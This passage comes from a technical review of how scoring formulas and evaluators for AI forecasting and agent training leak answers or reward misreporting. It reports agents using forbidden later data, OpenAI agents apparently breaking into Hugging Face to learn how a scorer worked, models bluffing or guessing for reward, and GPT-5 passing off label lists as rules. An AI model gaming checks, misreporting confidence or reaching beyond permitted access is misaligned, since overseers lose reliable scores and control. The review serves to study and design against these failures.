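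They split each model's written explanation into single claims and checked when each claim first became public knowledge. They weighted each claim by its Shapley value, the average change in the prediction score when the claim is added, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. The leakage measure is the leaked claims' share of the total weight, ignoring signs. If three claims have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and one of the smaller ones is leaked, the measure is 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

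Without search, leaked claims carried 0.2% to 0.6% of the weight, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to invented claims that happened to have later dates. With date-filtered search, the share rose to between 16.7% and 18.5%. They then added a program that checked the date of every claim and allowed only valid ones into the final forecast, which reduced the share to between 2.7% and 4.2%. The measure covers only the reasons a model writes down, so it would miss a leaked fact that influenced the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

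Ma and colleagues filter the evidence before the forecasting model reads it. Their system restricts searches to material dated before the day the question resolves. A second language model then removes any search result that contains later information. It is given the search result and the cutoff date but not the question or the answer, so it can't favour evidence that points to the right outcome.

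To measure the remaining leakage, Ma and colleagues had another model check 10,000 filtered results for facts from after the cutoff. It flagged 137, or 1.37%. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 unflagged results, which suggests the true rate is below about 1.7%.

However, a policy reads many results. If leaks were spread evenly at random, a policy that read ten would see at least one leak about 13% of the time. Most real leaks probably cluster around certain topics, and a later fact may not answer the question. The 1.37% also can't be compared directly with the one-third of pages in which El Lahib and colleagues found later information, because they examined longer passages from whole pages and their cutoffs were often much longer before the outcome.

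The choice of filter can affect scores more than the choice of model. Ma and colleagues had four models answer the same 300 questions. The models scored between 41 and 45 points out of 100 without search, and between 56 and 61 with search and both filters. With only the date filter, they scored another 13 to 16 points higher. That increase is larger than the 11-point spread across all 27 model configurations in the main benchmark, which used both filters.

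Not all of the extra 13 to 16 points came from leaks. The second filter removed more than half of the results, including some legitimate ones such as published schedules of future events. Filtering this strictly makes the reward less affected by leaks, but it also removes useful evidence.

### Comparing scores on either side of a training cutoff

Filtering search results doesn't stop a model from using outcomes it memorized in training. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues use only questions whose cutoff date falls after the model's published training cutoff. This leaves few questions for a recent model, so other developers use older questions and try to estimate how much the model has memorized.

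The usual test for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model's training text ends in December 2025, it may include the answer to a question that resolved in November but not to one that resolved in January. Better scores on the earlier questions then look like evidence of leakage.

A forecaster who had not seen the results would show the same pattern, because somebody who stopped reading the news in December would know more about events in January than about events in June. Zhang and Stadie call this legitimate advantage recency. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, and split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasters.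 Under the usual test, this difference would have been taken as evidence of leakage, even though no leakage was possible.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot separate the two effects. Let *m* be the average error measured on questions from before the cutoff, *m*₀ the error the model would have made with legitimate information only, and *L* the reduction due to leakage. Then

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*

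and the developer observes only *m*. If the measured Brier score is 0.10, the honest score could be anything from 0.10 to 1, so leakage could account for anything from 0 to 0.90. Adding more questions does not narrow this range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a model is clean either, because leakage could be hiding an honest weakness on the older questions.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a score. Suppose that leaked information moves the honest forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome. This multiplies the forecast's distance from the outcome by 1 − *w*. The Brier score squares that distance, so leakage removes a share 1 − (1 − *w*)² of the error. For example, an honest forecast of 0.2 for an event that happened has a Brier score of 0.64. Moving halfway to the truth gives a forecast of 0.6 and a score of 0.16, which removes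 three quarters of the error. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, its score would already be 0.01 and leakage could hardly improve it. Leakage therefore improves scores most on surprising outcomes, where a correct forecast might also impress a developer most.

To measure leakage, developers need information from outside the backtest. They can look only at questions close to the cutoff. Recency should change gradually from week to week, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there suggests leakage. They can also compare the model with a second one that could not have memorised any of the outcomes but whose accuracy changes with time in the same way. If the first model's accuracy drops by more, the excess is the estimated leakage. The second model has to be well matched. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately chose a poor match, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was too weak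 to benefit much from recent knowledge, the estimated leakage for one model rose to 0.055. With a better match, no model they tested this way showed significant leakage.

They checked these methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a language model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes for only one copy. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The error of the copy with the leaks jumped by 0.052 at the planted cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy.

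The jump revealed the leak but exaggerated its size, since the true average benefit on the affected questions was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no" in general. This made its forecasts worse after the cutoff, which enlarged the jump. A developer who subtracted the whole jump from the model's score would have overcorrected.

On commercial models, the methods gave one positive result for forecasting, a jump of 0.078 at the documented training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only 60 questions fell on one side of that date, against 339 on the other. Zhang and Stadie describe the jump as a footprint of contamination, not a measure of how much each forecast benefited. The negative forecasting results are less informative, because most of the comparisons could only detect effects larger than 0.05 to 0.11. In their analysis of coding problems, which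 an evaluator scores with tests, the success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points at the models' own cutoffs and did not change significantly at other models' cutoffs.

### Data recorded after the outcome

The columns of a scientific table can reveal the hidden results. Suppose the description of each compound includes the number of follow-up tests, and the chemists ordered follow-ups only for compounds that the assay had found active. A policy that reads this column can match the recorded results almost perfectly, but it will be useless for a compound that nobody has tested. The swap test would not detect this leak, because the column would stay the same.

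In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with AI agents that build models to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The agent chooses which columns of the patient's record the model will use. In the main experiment, the model is meant to predict this at admission, but the available columns include procedures, later complications and the length of the stay, none of which a doctor would know when admitting the patient.

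Each agent ran ten times on synthetic records under up to four sets of instructions. The table shows how many runs used at least one column that would not have been available at admission.

| Instructions | DeepSeek-chat, August 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the score | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Predict at admission and use no later information | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
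| The same, with a warning that a program will check for leaks | 5 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Maximise the score and revise the model after feedback from the checking program | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

All four agents used later information if nobody had told them when the prediction would be made. The two September models always obeyed an explicit rule, while DeepSeek-chat broke it in nine of ten runs. Bao and colleagues don't have the full logs of the August runs, so the evidence of disobedience is weaker than the evidence that agents exploit an unstated requirement. Zero leaks in ten runs is also compatible with a true leak rate as high as 31%. In a separate chat-based test, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaking columns even without the rule.

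The incentive is not specific to language models. Bao and colleagues also ran a simple program that repeatedly adds whichever column most improves the validation score, and it selected every leaking column in all ten runs. So when the instructions omit the time of prediction, the fault lies mainly with the designers.

Removing the leaking columns shows how much of the performance was real. Bao and colleagues measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when most of the patients flagged as high-risk die. On the synthetic records, a model scored 0.45 with all the columns and 0.27 without the leaking ones. On real data from 12 Chinese hospitals, the score of a model built by an AI agent fell from 0.28 to 0.14 without the leaking columns.

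Leakage had much less effect on a more common measure, the AUROC, which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On 430,731 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public dataset, leakage raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUROC by only 0.07. Only 2% of these patients died, so a model can rank most survivors below the patients who died and still fill its list of high-risk patients with people who will survive. Leakage removes these false alarms, which greatly improves the AUPRC but barely changes the AUROC. A developer who watches only the AUROC might therefore not notice the leakage.

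Bao and colleagues also compared ways of catching the leaks. A filter that looked for forbidden column names caught the leak in all ten runs, but in none after the researchers renamed the columns. Another program traced each column to its source and checked when the hospital recorded it. This program caught the leak in all ten runs with either set of names. It rejects any column of unknown origin, but it relies on what the agent declares, so a false declaration could get past it. Independent clinicians have not yet confirmed the researchers' judgements about when each piece of information is available.

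### Keeping the evaluator away from the agent

An agent that can run commands and edit files may be able to reach the record or the evaluator directly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, apparently with the main aim of understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Designers keep the evaluator and its data outside the agent's workspace to prevent copying and tampering.

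*MELD* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language model agents that designs and improves machine learning programs. A private evaluator scores each program outside the agents' workspace. The agents have no access to the test labels, the scoring files or the evaluator's internal state. The system also restores all three before each validation, so if an agent alters a scoring file, the change should not affect later scores. For game-playing tasks, the evaluator also keeps the opponent's random choices separate from the agent's program and builds a clean directory for every test.

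This arrangement protects the files, but the agents could still learn about their contents from the scores, because they submit many programs and the evaluator returns a score for each. Bao and colleagues close this route in their experiments by reserving one group of patients for a final test. They freeze the agent's submission, score it once on these patients and allow no revision afterwards.

Keeping the evaluator private also doesn't hide facts that are public elsewhere. One of Tang and colleagues' tasks is to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and lists of the survivors have long been available. Their system reached 97.2% accuracy, compared with the 83.0% they give for the best human-designed solution. It may have remembered the passengers, but their test may also just be easier than the one behind the human figure, since the simple starting program scored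 94.3% when they measured it again in their own setup.

Another approach gives the agent some of the tests and hides the rest. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) used AI agents to turn 1,000 machine learning papers into research tasks, in which another agent tries to improve on the paper's method. An average task has 16 visible measurements and 16 hidden ones. The agent can test its work freely on the visible measurements, but a method tuned to them should do worse on the hidden ones.

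Lu and colleagues' leaderboards average the scores on the visible and hidden measurements, so a method that gains 20 points on the visible ones and nothing on the hidden ones gets the same average as a method that gains 10 on both. Reporting the scores separately would distinguish the two methods. In one version of the tasks, the agent doesn't receive the paper's method and has to invent its own, but the paper is public and may have been in the agent's pretraining data.

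The scientific repair tasks of Geng and colleagues have a similar problem, even though the developers screen each task for leaked answers when they package it. Many of the tasks consist of working scientific software with a deliberately added fault. If the original software is public, a model's pretraining data may include the correct code, which screening the package would not reveal.

Hiding the evaluator is more complicated when it scores each step of the work. In *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent tests a scientific hypothesis by writing and running code over many turns. It sees the hypothesis, the dataset and the output of its code, but not the verifier, the graph of required pieces of evidence or its own progress through that graph.

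The agent earns a reward whenever a turn establishes a new piece of evidence whose prerequisites are complete. If a task requires four pieces of evidence and a final submission, each of the five steps is worth 0.2. The agent gets nothing for repeating a step or for combining several analyses in one turn. It can't earn the final 0.2 until it has completed the other steps, so it can't collect the full reward just by guessing the conclusion. If it could see the graph of steps and prerequisites, it might learn to satisfy each check without working out which analysis the hypothesis called for.

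Rewarding each step also reveals more of the hidden record to the training algorithm than a single final reward does, because it shows which turns the verifier accepted as well as whether the whole attempt succeeded. If the same task recurs often enough, the policy could memorise the sequence of accepted turns, as it could memorise a compound's label.

Some of this sequence reaches the policy even before reinforcement learning, when Xu and colleagues train it on example solutions that another program produces by following the hidden graph. They remove the graph's labels, the reference values and the verifier's tolerances from the examples, but keep the order of the steps because the examples are meant to teach the policy how to carry out an analysis. To find out whether the policy has learned how to do this or has only learned the order, developers would need to test it on tasks whose graphs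 were not used to produce the examples.

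## What the scoring formula rewards

Even if the recorded results are perfectly isolated from the policy, the scoring formula can reward the policy more for misreporting what it has inferred. Some formulas give the highest reward for an honest estimate, but others give more for exaggeration, a blind guess or an answer that the evaluator can't read.

### Why the Brier score favours honest forecasts

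Let *q* be the probability that a compound is active, given its description, and *p* the probability that the policy states. The Brier loss is (1 − *p*)² if the compound is active and *p*² if it is not, so the expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Both sides expand to *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*. The first term on the right is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, and the second does not depend on *p*, so forecasting *q* gives a lower expected loss than any other forecast. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The proof assumes *q* is fixed, so it does not cover forecasts that change the events they predict.

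Without descriptions, the only information available to a policy is that *q* = 0.1. If it always outputs 0.1, its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If it always outputs 0, its expected loss is 0.10.

The honest forecast of 0.1 scores slightly better than a forecast of 0, but only because of the rare active compounds. Stating 0.1 instead of 0 raises the penalty by 0.01 on each of the 900 inactive compounds and lowers it by 0.19 on each of the 100 active ones. Training can teach the honest forecast only if it gives those rare, large reductions their full weight.

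The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result, is also proper. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that it is more sensitive to extreme errors than the Brier score. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0 that a compound is active and it turns out to be active, the penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the logarithmic score.

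### Accuracy and prizes for ranking first

Suppose the policy must answer "active" or "inactive" and earns 1 for matching the record. If it answers "active" with probability *p*, its expected reward is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + *p*(2*q* − 1)

This is linear in *p*, so its maximum is at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1. With *q* = 0.7, answering "active" 70% of the time earns 0.58 on average, while answering it every time earns 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the policy towards complete certainty, even when the description supports only moderate confidence.

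A developer who asks for probabilities can create the same incentive by scoring them with absolute error instead of squared error. The expected absolute error |*p* − *y*|, where *y* is the outcome coded 0 or 1, is 1 minus the expression above, so the best report is 1 when *q* is above 0.5 and 0 when *q* is below 0.5.

In mathematics, where the question determines the answer, certainty is also the best report under a proper score. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, found that the choice of formula can still matter there, because a model with limited training and capacity remains unsure of many answers. They trained four small language models on multiple-choice questions, applying the Brier score to the probabilities each model gave the options after its reasoning, and compared these models with ones trained by GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards. A user who accepted only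 the most confident answers and tolerated a 20% error rate could accept answers to 12.3 to 38.2 percentage points more of the questions with the Brier-trained models. On a different task, checking proposed maths answers, confidence could become a better guide to errors while overall accuracy fell.

Gao and colleagues also warn against averaging several forecasts before scoring them. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 and a policy states 0 in one sample and 1 in another. The average, 0.5, has the lowest possible expected loss, 0.25. But a user who asks once gets only one of the two forecasts, and each has an expected loss of 0.5.

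A prize for the best forecast creates a different incentive. Suppose two policies forecast whether a compound is active, with *q* = 0.1, and the one with the lower Brier loss wins. If the rival states 0.1, a policy that states anything lower wins whenever the compound is inactive, which is 90% of the time. Now suppose ten rivals all state 0. A policy that also states 0 earns an eleventh of the prize, or about 9%. Any higher forecast, even 1, wins the whole prize whenever the compound is active, which averages 10% of the prize. The best report therefore depends on what the rivals do, and the honest forecast has no special advantage.

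### Turtel and colleagues' forecasting study

Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting model on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For each question, they picked a random forecast date between its opening and scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a second experiment, they added about 100,000 questions that a program had generated.

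They tested the model on another 1,265 Polymarket questions, whose forecast dates fell after the last training question resolved. To keep the selection of resolved questions from hinting at the answers, they included only questions scheduled to close before the dataset was built. They also used OpenAI's o3 model to find and exclude questions whose headlines contained information from after the forecast date.

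The study compared four training algorithms. Standard GRPO used four outputs per question. A modified GRPO subtracted the group's average reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. ReMax subtracted a learned estimate of the usual reward instead of the group's average. Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, was a baseline. With 10,000 training questions, ReMax had the best Brier score, 0.199.

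The table shows the results with the larger training set. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. For example, forecasts of about 70% should come true about 70% of the time. Lower is better in both columns.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
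| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax has a small but statistically significant advantage over o1, a much larger model, while modified GRPO's advantage is not statistically significant. Combining several forecasts usually improves a Brier score, so the table does not show that ReMax is the better algorithm. Both trained models were much less accurate than the market.

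In the trading simulation, with one-share bets on every question, the ReMax model still made a profit of $52 on a total cost of $433, and modified GRPO made $54 on $428. OpenAI's o1 made $39. Nearly all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were near 0 or 100 cents, the model did no better than chance against the market.

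By a rough calculation, luck could explain the $13 lead over o1 but is unlikely to explain the $52 profit. If market prices are about right, the market's Brier score of 0.151 is also the average variance of a one-share bet, so the total from 1,265 independent bets would have a standard deviation of about $14.

A model can be less accurate than the market and still profit, because a one-share bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true probability is 0.6 and the model forecasts 0.9. The model's expected Brier loss is 0.3² + 0.24, or 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the market. But the model buys a share for 51 cents that is worth 60 cents on average. A forecast of 0.55 would have led to the same bet, so if a developer used this profit as the training reward, the policy would earn no more for forecasting 0.6 than for forecasting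 0.9.

### How GRPO can undo a proper score

The training algorithm can also change what a model learns from a proper score. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and GRPO samples two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.8. Both are off by 0.1, so their expected Brier losses are equal.

| | Loss of 0.6 | Loss of 0.8 | Advantage of 0.6 | Advantage of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | 0.16 | 0.04 | −1 | +1 |
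| Event does not happen (30%) | 0.36 | 0.64 | +1 | −1 |
| Expected value | 0.22 | 0.22 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

When GRPO samples two forecasts per group, dividing by the standard deviation always gives the better-scoring one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however far apart their Brier scores are. The forecast of 0.8 beats the forecast of 0.6 by 0.12 when the event happens and loses by 0.28 when it doesn't, but after the division both margins count the same. Its expected advantage is therefore 0.8 higher, even though the two forecasts have the same expected Brier score.

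Larger groups have a similar problem once their forecasts cluster together. Suppose the forecasts lie close to *p*, with a standard deviation of *s*. Raising one of them slightly improves its reward at a rate of 2(1 − *p*) if the event happens and reduces it at a rate of 2*p* if it does not. The standard deviation of the group's rewards is about 2(1 − *p*)*s* in the first case and 2*ps* in the second. Dividing by it leaves a gain of 1/*s* and a loss of 1/*s*, so the average push is

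(2*q* − 1)/*s*

Absolute error creates an incentive to raise the forecast whenever *q* is above 0.5, however high the forecast already is. The same cancellation occurs with the logarithmic score.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated the effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first trained a minimal model on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, using the logarithmic score as the reward. The model could state any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. Under GRPO, it learned to state 99% for every category with a probability above one half and 1% for every category below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without GRPO's division.

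All the algorithms got about 75% of the questions right when Bereket and Leskovec counted a forecast above 50% as a "yes", so accuracy did not show a difference between them. But the GRPO model's forecasts no longer distinguished a probability of 0.55 from one of 0.95. Its AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts rank the questions, was 0.75 instead of 0.82.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on results from a laboratory experiment. Biologists had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes in human cells, one gene at a time. For each of 50 patterns of gene activity, the model had to output the probability that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect the pattern. They tested the model on genes that were not in the training data.

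| Algorithm | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

RLOO compares each output with the average of the others in its group, and PPO trains a second network to estimate the usual reward. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation. The fix for GRPO is therefore to drop the division, as the modified version does.

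Bereket and Leskovec prove that the expected value of the resulting advantage is proportional to the true advantage, so honest forecasts remain optimal under a proper score. They trained models only with the logarithmic score, but their calculations for the Brier score show the same bias. They found that the bias is small when forecasts are spread evenly from 1% to 99% and grows as they become more confident.

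Turtel and colleagues found a similar difference with the Brier score. With standard GRPO and no extra safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were. Extreme forecasts can be right, but the GRPO model sometimes gave a probability of 1 in the same output as a caveat that it might have missed something.

In the compound example, the division could remove the most useful information from the forecasts. Suppose again that a chemical feature splits 1,000 compounds into a group of 200, of which 40% are active, and a group of 800, of which 2.5% are active. Both probabilities are below one half, so standard GRPO would push both forecasts towards 0. The expected loss would rise from about 0.068 to 0.10, and the chemists could no longer tell from the forecasts which group to test first.

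Dropping the division does not make the training data representative. Strong effects are rare in the CRISPR experiment, but Bereket and Leskovec trained and tested on equal numbers of strong and negligible effects. A forecast calibrated on such a balanced set can be far too high in ordinary use. If developers trained on the 100 active compounds and 100 randomly chosen inactive ones, the best constant forecast would be 0.5. A forecast of 0.9 in that set would correspond to only 0.5 among all 1,000 compounds, which include the same active compounds but nine times as many inactive ones.

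### Unreadable answers

Language models sometimes give answers from which the evaluator can't extract a probability. Developers have to assign a reward to these answers too, and if it is too high, gibberish can become the best option. In training, Turtel and colleagues assigned unreadable answers a loss of 1, the worst possible Brier loss. In evaluation they assigned only 0.25, the same loss as for a forecast of 0.5.

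Suppose a developer used the 0.25 charge in training. A policy that states 0.9 for an event with a probability of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.33, as in the trading example, so it would do better by writing something unreadable. Since *q*(1 − *q*) equals 0.25 − (*q* − 0.5)², an unreadable answer pays better whenever

|*p* − *q*| > |*q* − 0.5|

that is, whenever the forecast misses the true probability by more than the true probability differs from one half. A calibrated policy never benefits from being unreadable. An overconfident one benefits most often on questions that are close to even. It could do equally well by stating 0.5, but the reward gives it no reason to prefer that to gibberish.

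A loss of 1 removes this incentive, because no readable forecast can have a higher expected loss. Bereket and Leskovec likewise gave unreadable answers the worst reward available. But a harsh penalty can weaken the training signal from differences between readable forecasts. If three forecasts have losses of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, adding an unreadable answer with a loss of 1 to the group increases the standard deviation from about 0.05 to 0.39. Under standard GRPO, the differences between the three forecasts then count for only an eighth as much.

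Turtel and colleagues found gibberish in some outputs, including sentences that switched between English and Chinese, even though they trained with the harsh penalty. The gibberish appeared when they removed the division from GRPO, and the model could still end such a text with a readable number. They added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Such penalties don't change the best forecast as long as their size doesn't depend on the stated probability.

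### OpenForecaster's combined reward

A policy can also avoid a difficult forecast while writing readable text. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model called OpenForecaster on questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gives one answer and a probability *p* that it is right. Another language model checks the answer against the recorded one.

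The reward is the sum of two parts. The accuracy part is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other part adapts the Brier score:

- 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the answer is correct
- −*p*² if it is wrong

Let *q* now be the probability that the named answer is correct. The expected Brier part is *q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to 2*pq* − *p*². Adding the accuracy part gives an expected total of

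*q* + 2*pq* − *p*² = *q* + *q*² − (*p* − *q*)²

For any given answer, the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating *p* = *q*, which gives *q* + *q*². This grows with *q*, so the policy should name the answer it considers most likely and state the true probability that the answer is correct. The Brier part alone has the same optimum, with an expected reward of *q*².

The accuracy part gives the policy more reason to guess on difficult questions. Suppose its best guess has a 5% chance of being right. Under the Brier part alone, guessing and honestly stating 0.05 gives an average reward of 0.0025, while answering "Unknown" with a probability of 0 gives 0. Adding the accuracy part raises the average reward for the honest guess to 0.0525. If the policy is overconfident and states 0.2 for the same guess, its average reward is −0.02 under the Brier part alone, which is worse than answering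 "Unknown", but +0.03 under the combined reward. A model trained on the Brier part alone answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples, compared with about 4% under the combined reward.

The combined reward encourages the policy to guess a specific answer even when its confidence is very low, so users have to pay attention to the stated probability. Chandak and colleagues suggest substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a probability below 0.1.

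The instructions printed in the paper describe the score inconsistently. One copy gives the score for a wrong answer as (−1 − *p*)², which would be positive and would reward confident mistakes. The worked example gives −0.25 for a correct answer and −1.25 for a wrong one at *p* = 0.5, which implies

- −(1 − *p*)² if the answer is correct
- −1 − *p*² if it is wrong

This is the Brier part minus 1. The instructions omit the accuracy part, but both versions have the same optimum, so a policy that followed the worked example would still name its most likely answer and state an honest probability.

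Subtracting 1 from the score of every readable forecast changes how those forecasts compare with outputs that the formula doesn't cover. Chandak and colleagues give an unreadable answer a score of −1. On the scale they used for training, a readable answer scores higher than that unless the policy was certain and wrong, in which case it also scores −1. On the scale in the instructions, every wrong answer with a probability above 0 would score below −1, so an overconfident policy could gain by giving unreadable answers.

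### When guessing beats abstaining

Many reward formulas don't require the policy to state a probability. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so training teaches the policy to guess.

Developers can subtract a penalty λ for wrong answers. Answering has an expected reward of *q* − λ(1 − *q*), so it beats abstaining when

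*q* > λ/(1 + λ)

In the compound example, a policy that knows only that 90% of compounds are inactive would keep answering "inactive" until the penalty exceeded 9.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this rule on grade-school maths problems. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. At that accuracy, the rule predicts that answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining as long as the penalty is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems.

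| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy above which answering pays | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.93, abstaining scored higher than answering at the start, but within 40 steps the model's accuracy rose above 75% and answering became the better choice. At a penalty of 9.38, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering.

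The formula favours abstaining only on problems where the policy is likely to be wrong, but the model learned to abstain less selectively. Under the highest penalty, it abstained even on problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Under the two lowest penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its success rate had been so low that abstaining would have scored better on average. The experiment used one small model, with one or two runs per penalty, so larger models might learn to abstain more selectively.

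A similar choice arises when the evaluator can check only one of two answers. Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a program had a bug. The answer "buggy" earned *r* if it came with an input on which the program failed, and nothing otherwise. The answer "correct" always earned *b*, because passing tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. On a buggy program, a policy that can find a failing input with probability *q* has an expected reward of *qr* if it looks for one and *b* if it bluffs by answering "correct". Bluffing has the higher expected reward whenever *b* > *qr*.

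One of Bottman and Oblomkov's models found a working example in 73.5% of its attempts, and *b* was 0.3, so trying should have been worthwhile when *r* exceeded about 0.41. With *r* at 0.39, the model stopped reporting bugs entirely, although it had called 66% of buggy programs buggy before training. With *r* at 0.82, it identified 74% of buggy programs. Raising *r* to 1.23 increased this to 93%, but the model then called only 45% of correct programs correct, down from 80%. Each figure comes from a single training run. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, the false alarms arise because rewarding the answer "buggy" on one program makes it more likely on others.

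The balance between trying and bluffing can also shift during training as the policy's skill improves. Bottman and Oblomkov showed this with a logic task in which bluffing initially earned about 5% more reward than trying. In four runs, a checker rewarded only valid attempts. All four models bluffed more at first and then less, and ended up giving the honest answer in 68% to 85% of the cases where bluffing was possible. In four other runs, a lottery rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Improving did not increase those models' reward, and all of them ended up bluffing almost every time.

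These experiments used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. With the division, the size of a penalty can stop mattering. If a group contains one answer and one "I don't know", the answer gets an advantage of +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. A developer might set λ to 9 so that the policy answers only when it is at least 90% sure, but in groups of two, training would reward answering whenever the policy was more than 50% sure. Bottman and Oblomkov find that in larger groups, the shift in this threshold depends on the group size and on how much the success rate varies between problems.

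## How outputs match the record without doing the task

Even when the record is secret and the scoring formula is sound, the evaluator can only compare an output with the results it holds, and those results cover only part of what a correct answer must satisfy. For example, three software tests show what a program does on three inputs, while the task may involve millions. An output can therefore match the record and still fail the task.

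Some incorrect outputs pass by luck. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs and the evaluator tests it on *k* inputs chosen at random. It passes every test with probability 0.99^*k*, which is 97% for three tests and 35% for 105. A program that fails on 20% of inputs passes three tests 51% of the time but almost never passes 105. Hiding the tests doesn't lower these probabilities, because they already assume the program wasn't fitted to the tests.

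### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports the case mentioned earlier, which Moya and colleagues cite, of models that listed labels instead of stating a rule. Each task describes some trains and tells the model whether each one goes east or west. For example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model must find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", but it can instead answer "train0 goes east". The evaluator applies this answer to the two trains and accepts it because both labels come out right.

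Some of the lists looked like rules. In one case, GPT-5 answered that a train goes east if it contains one particular named car, or another, and so on. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model may be under pressure to conceal the shortcut. But their evaluator also accepted plain lists, so it created no incentive to disguise them.

Renaming the objects and checking the same answer again helps separate lists from rules. Train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red. A rule about red cars still works, while a list that names train0 fails, because no train has that name any more. An answer that passes with the original names but fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut. A model could still pass both checks by describing each eastbound train with its exact combination of colours, lengths and loads, which would be little better than a list.

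On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it had more computation for reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Tasks solved with a rule that survived renaming | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 0 |
| Medium | 68% | 32 |
| High | 80% | 84 |

The paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 shortcuts at high effort. The extra effort also produced many more genuine solutions. Most of the shortcuts came on the hardest tasks, where the model might otherwise have had no answer. The smaller GPT-5 nano listed labels on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks and found a genuine rule on only 3% of them.

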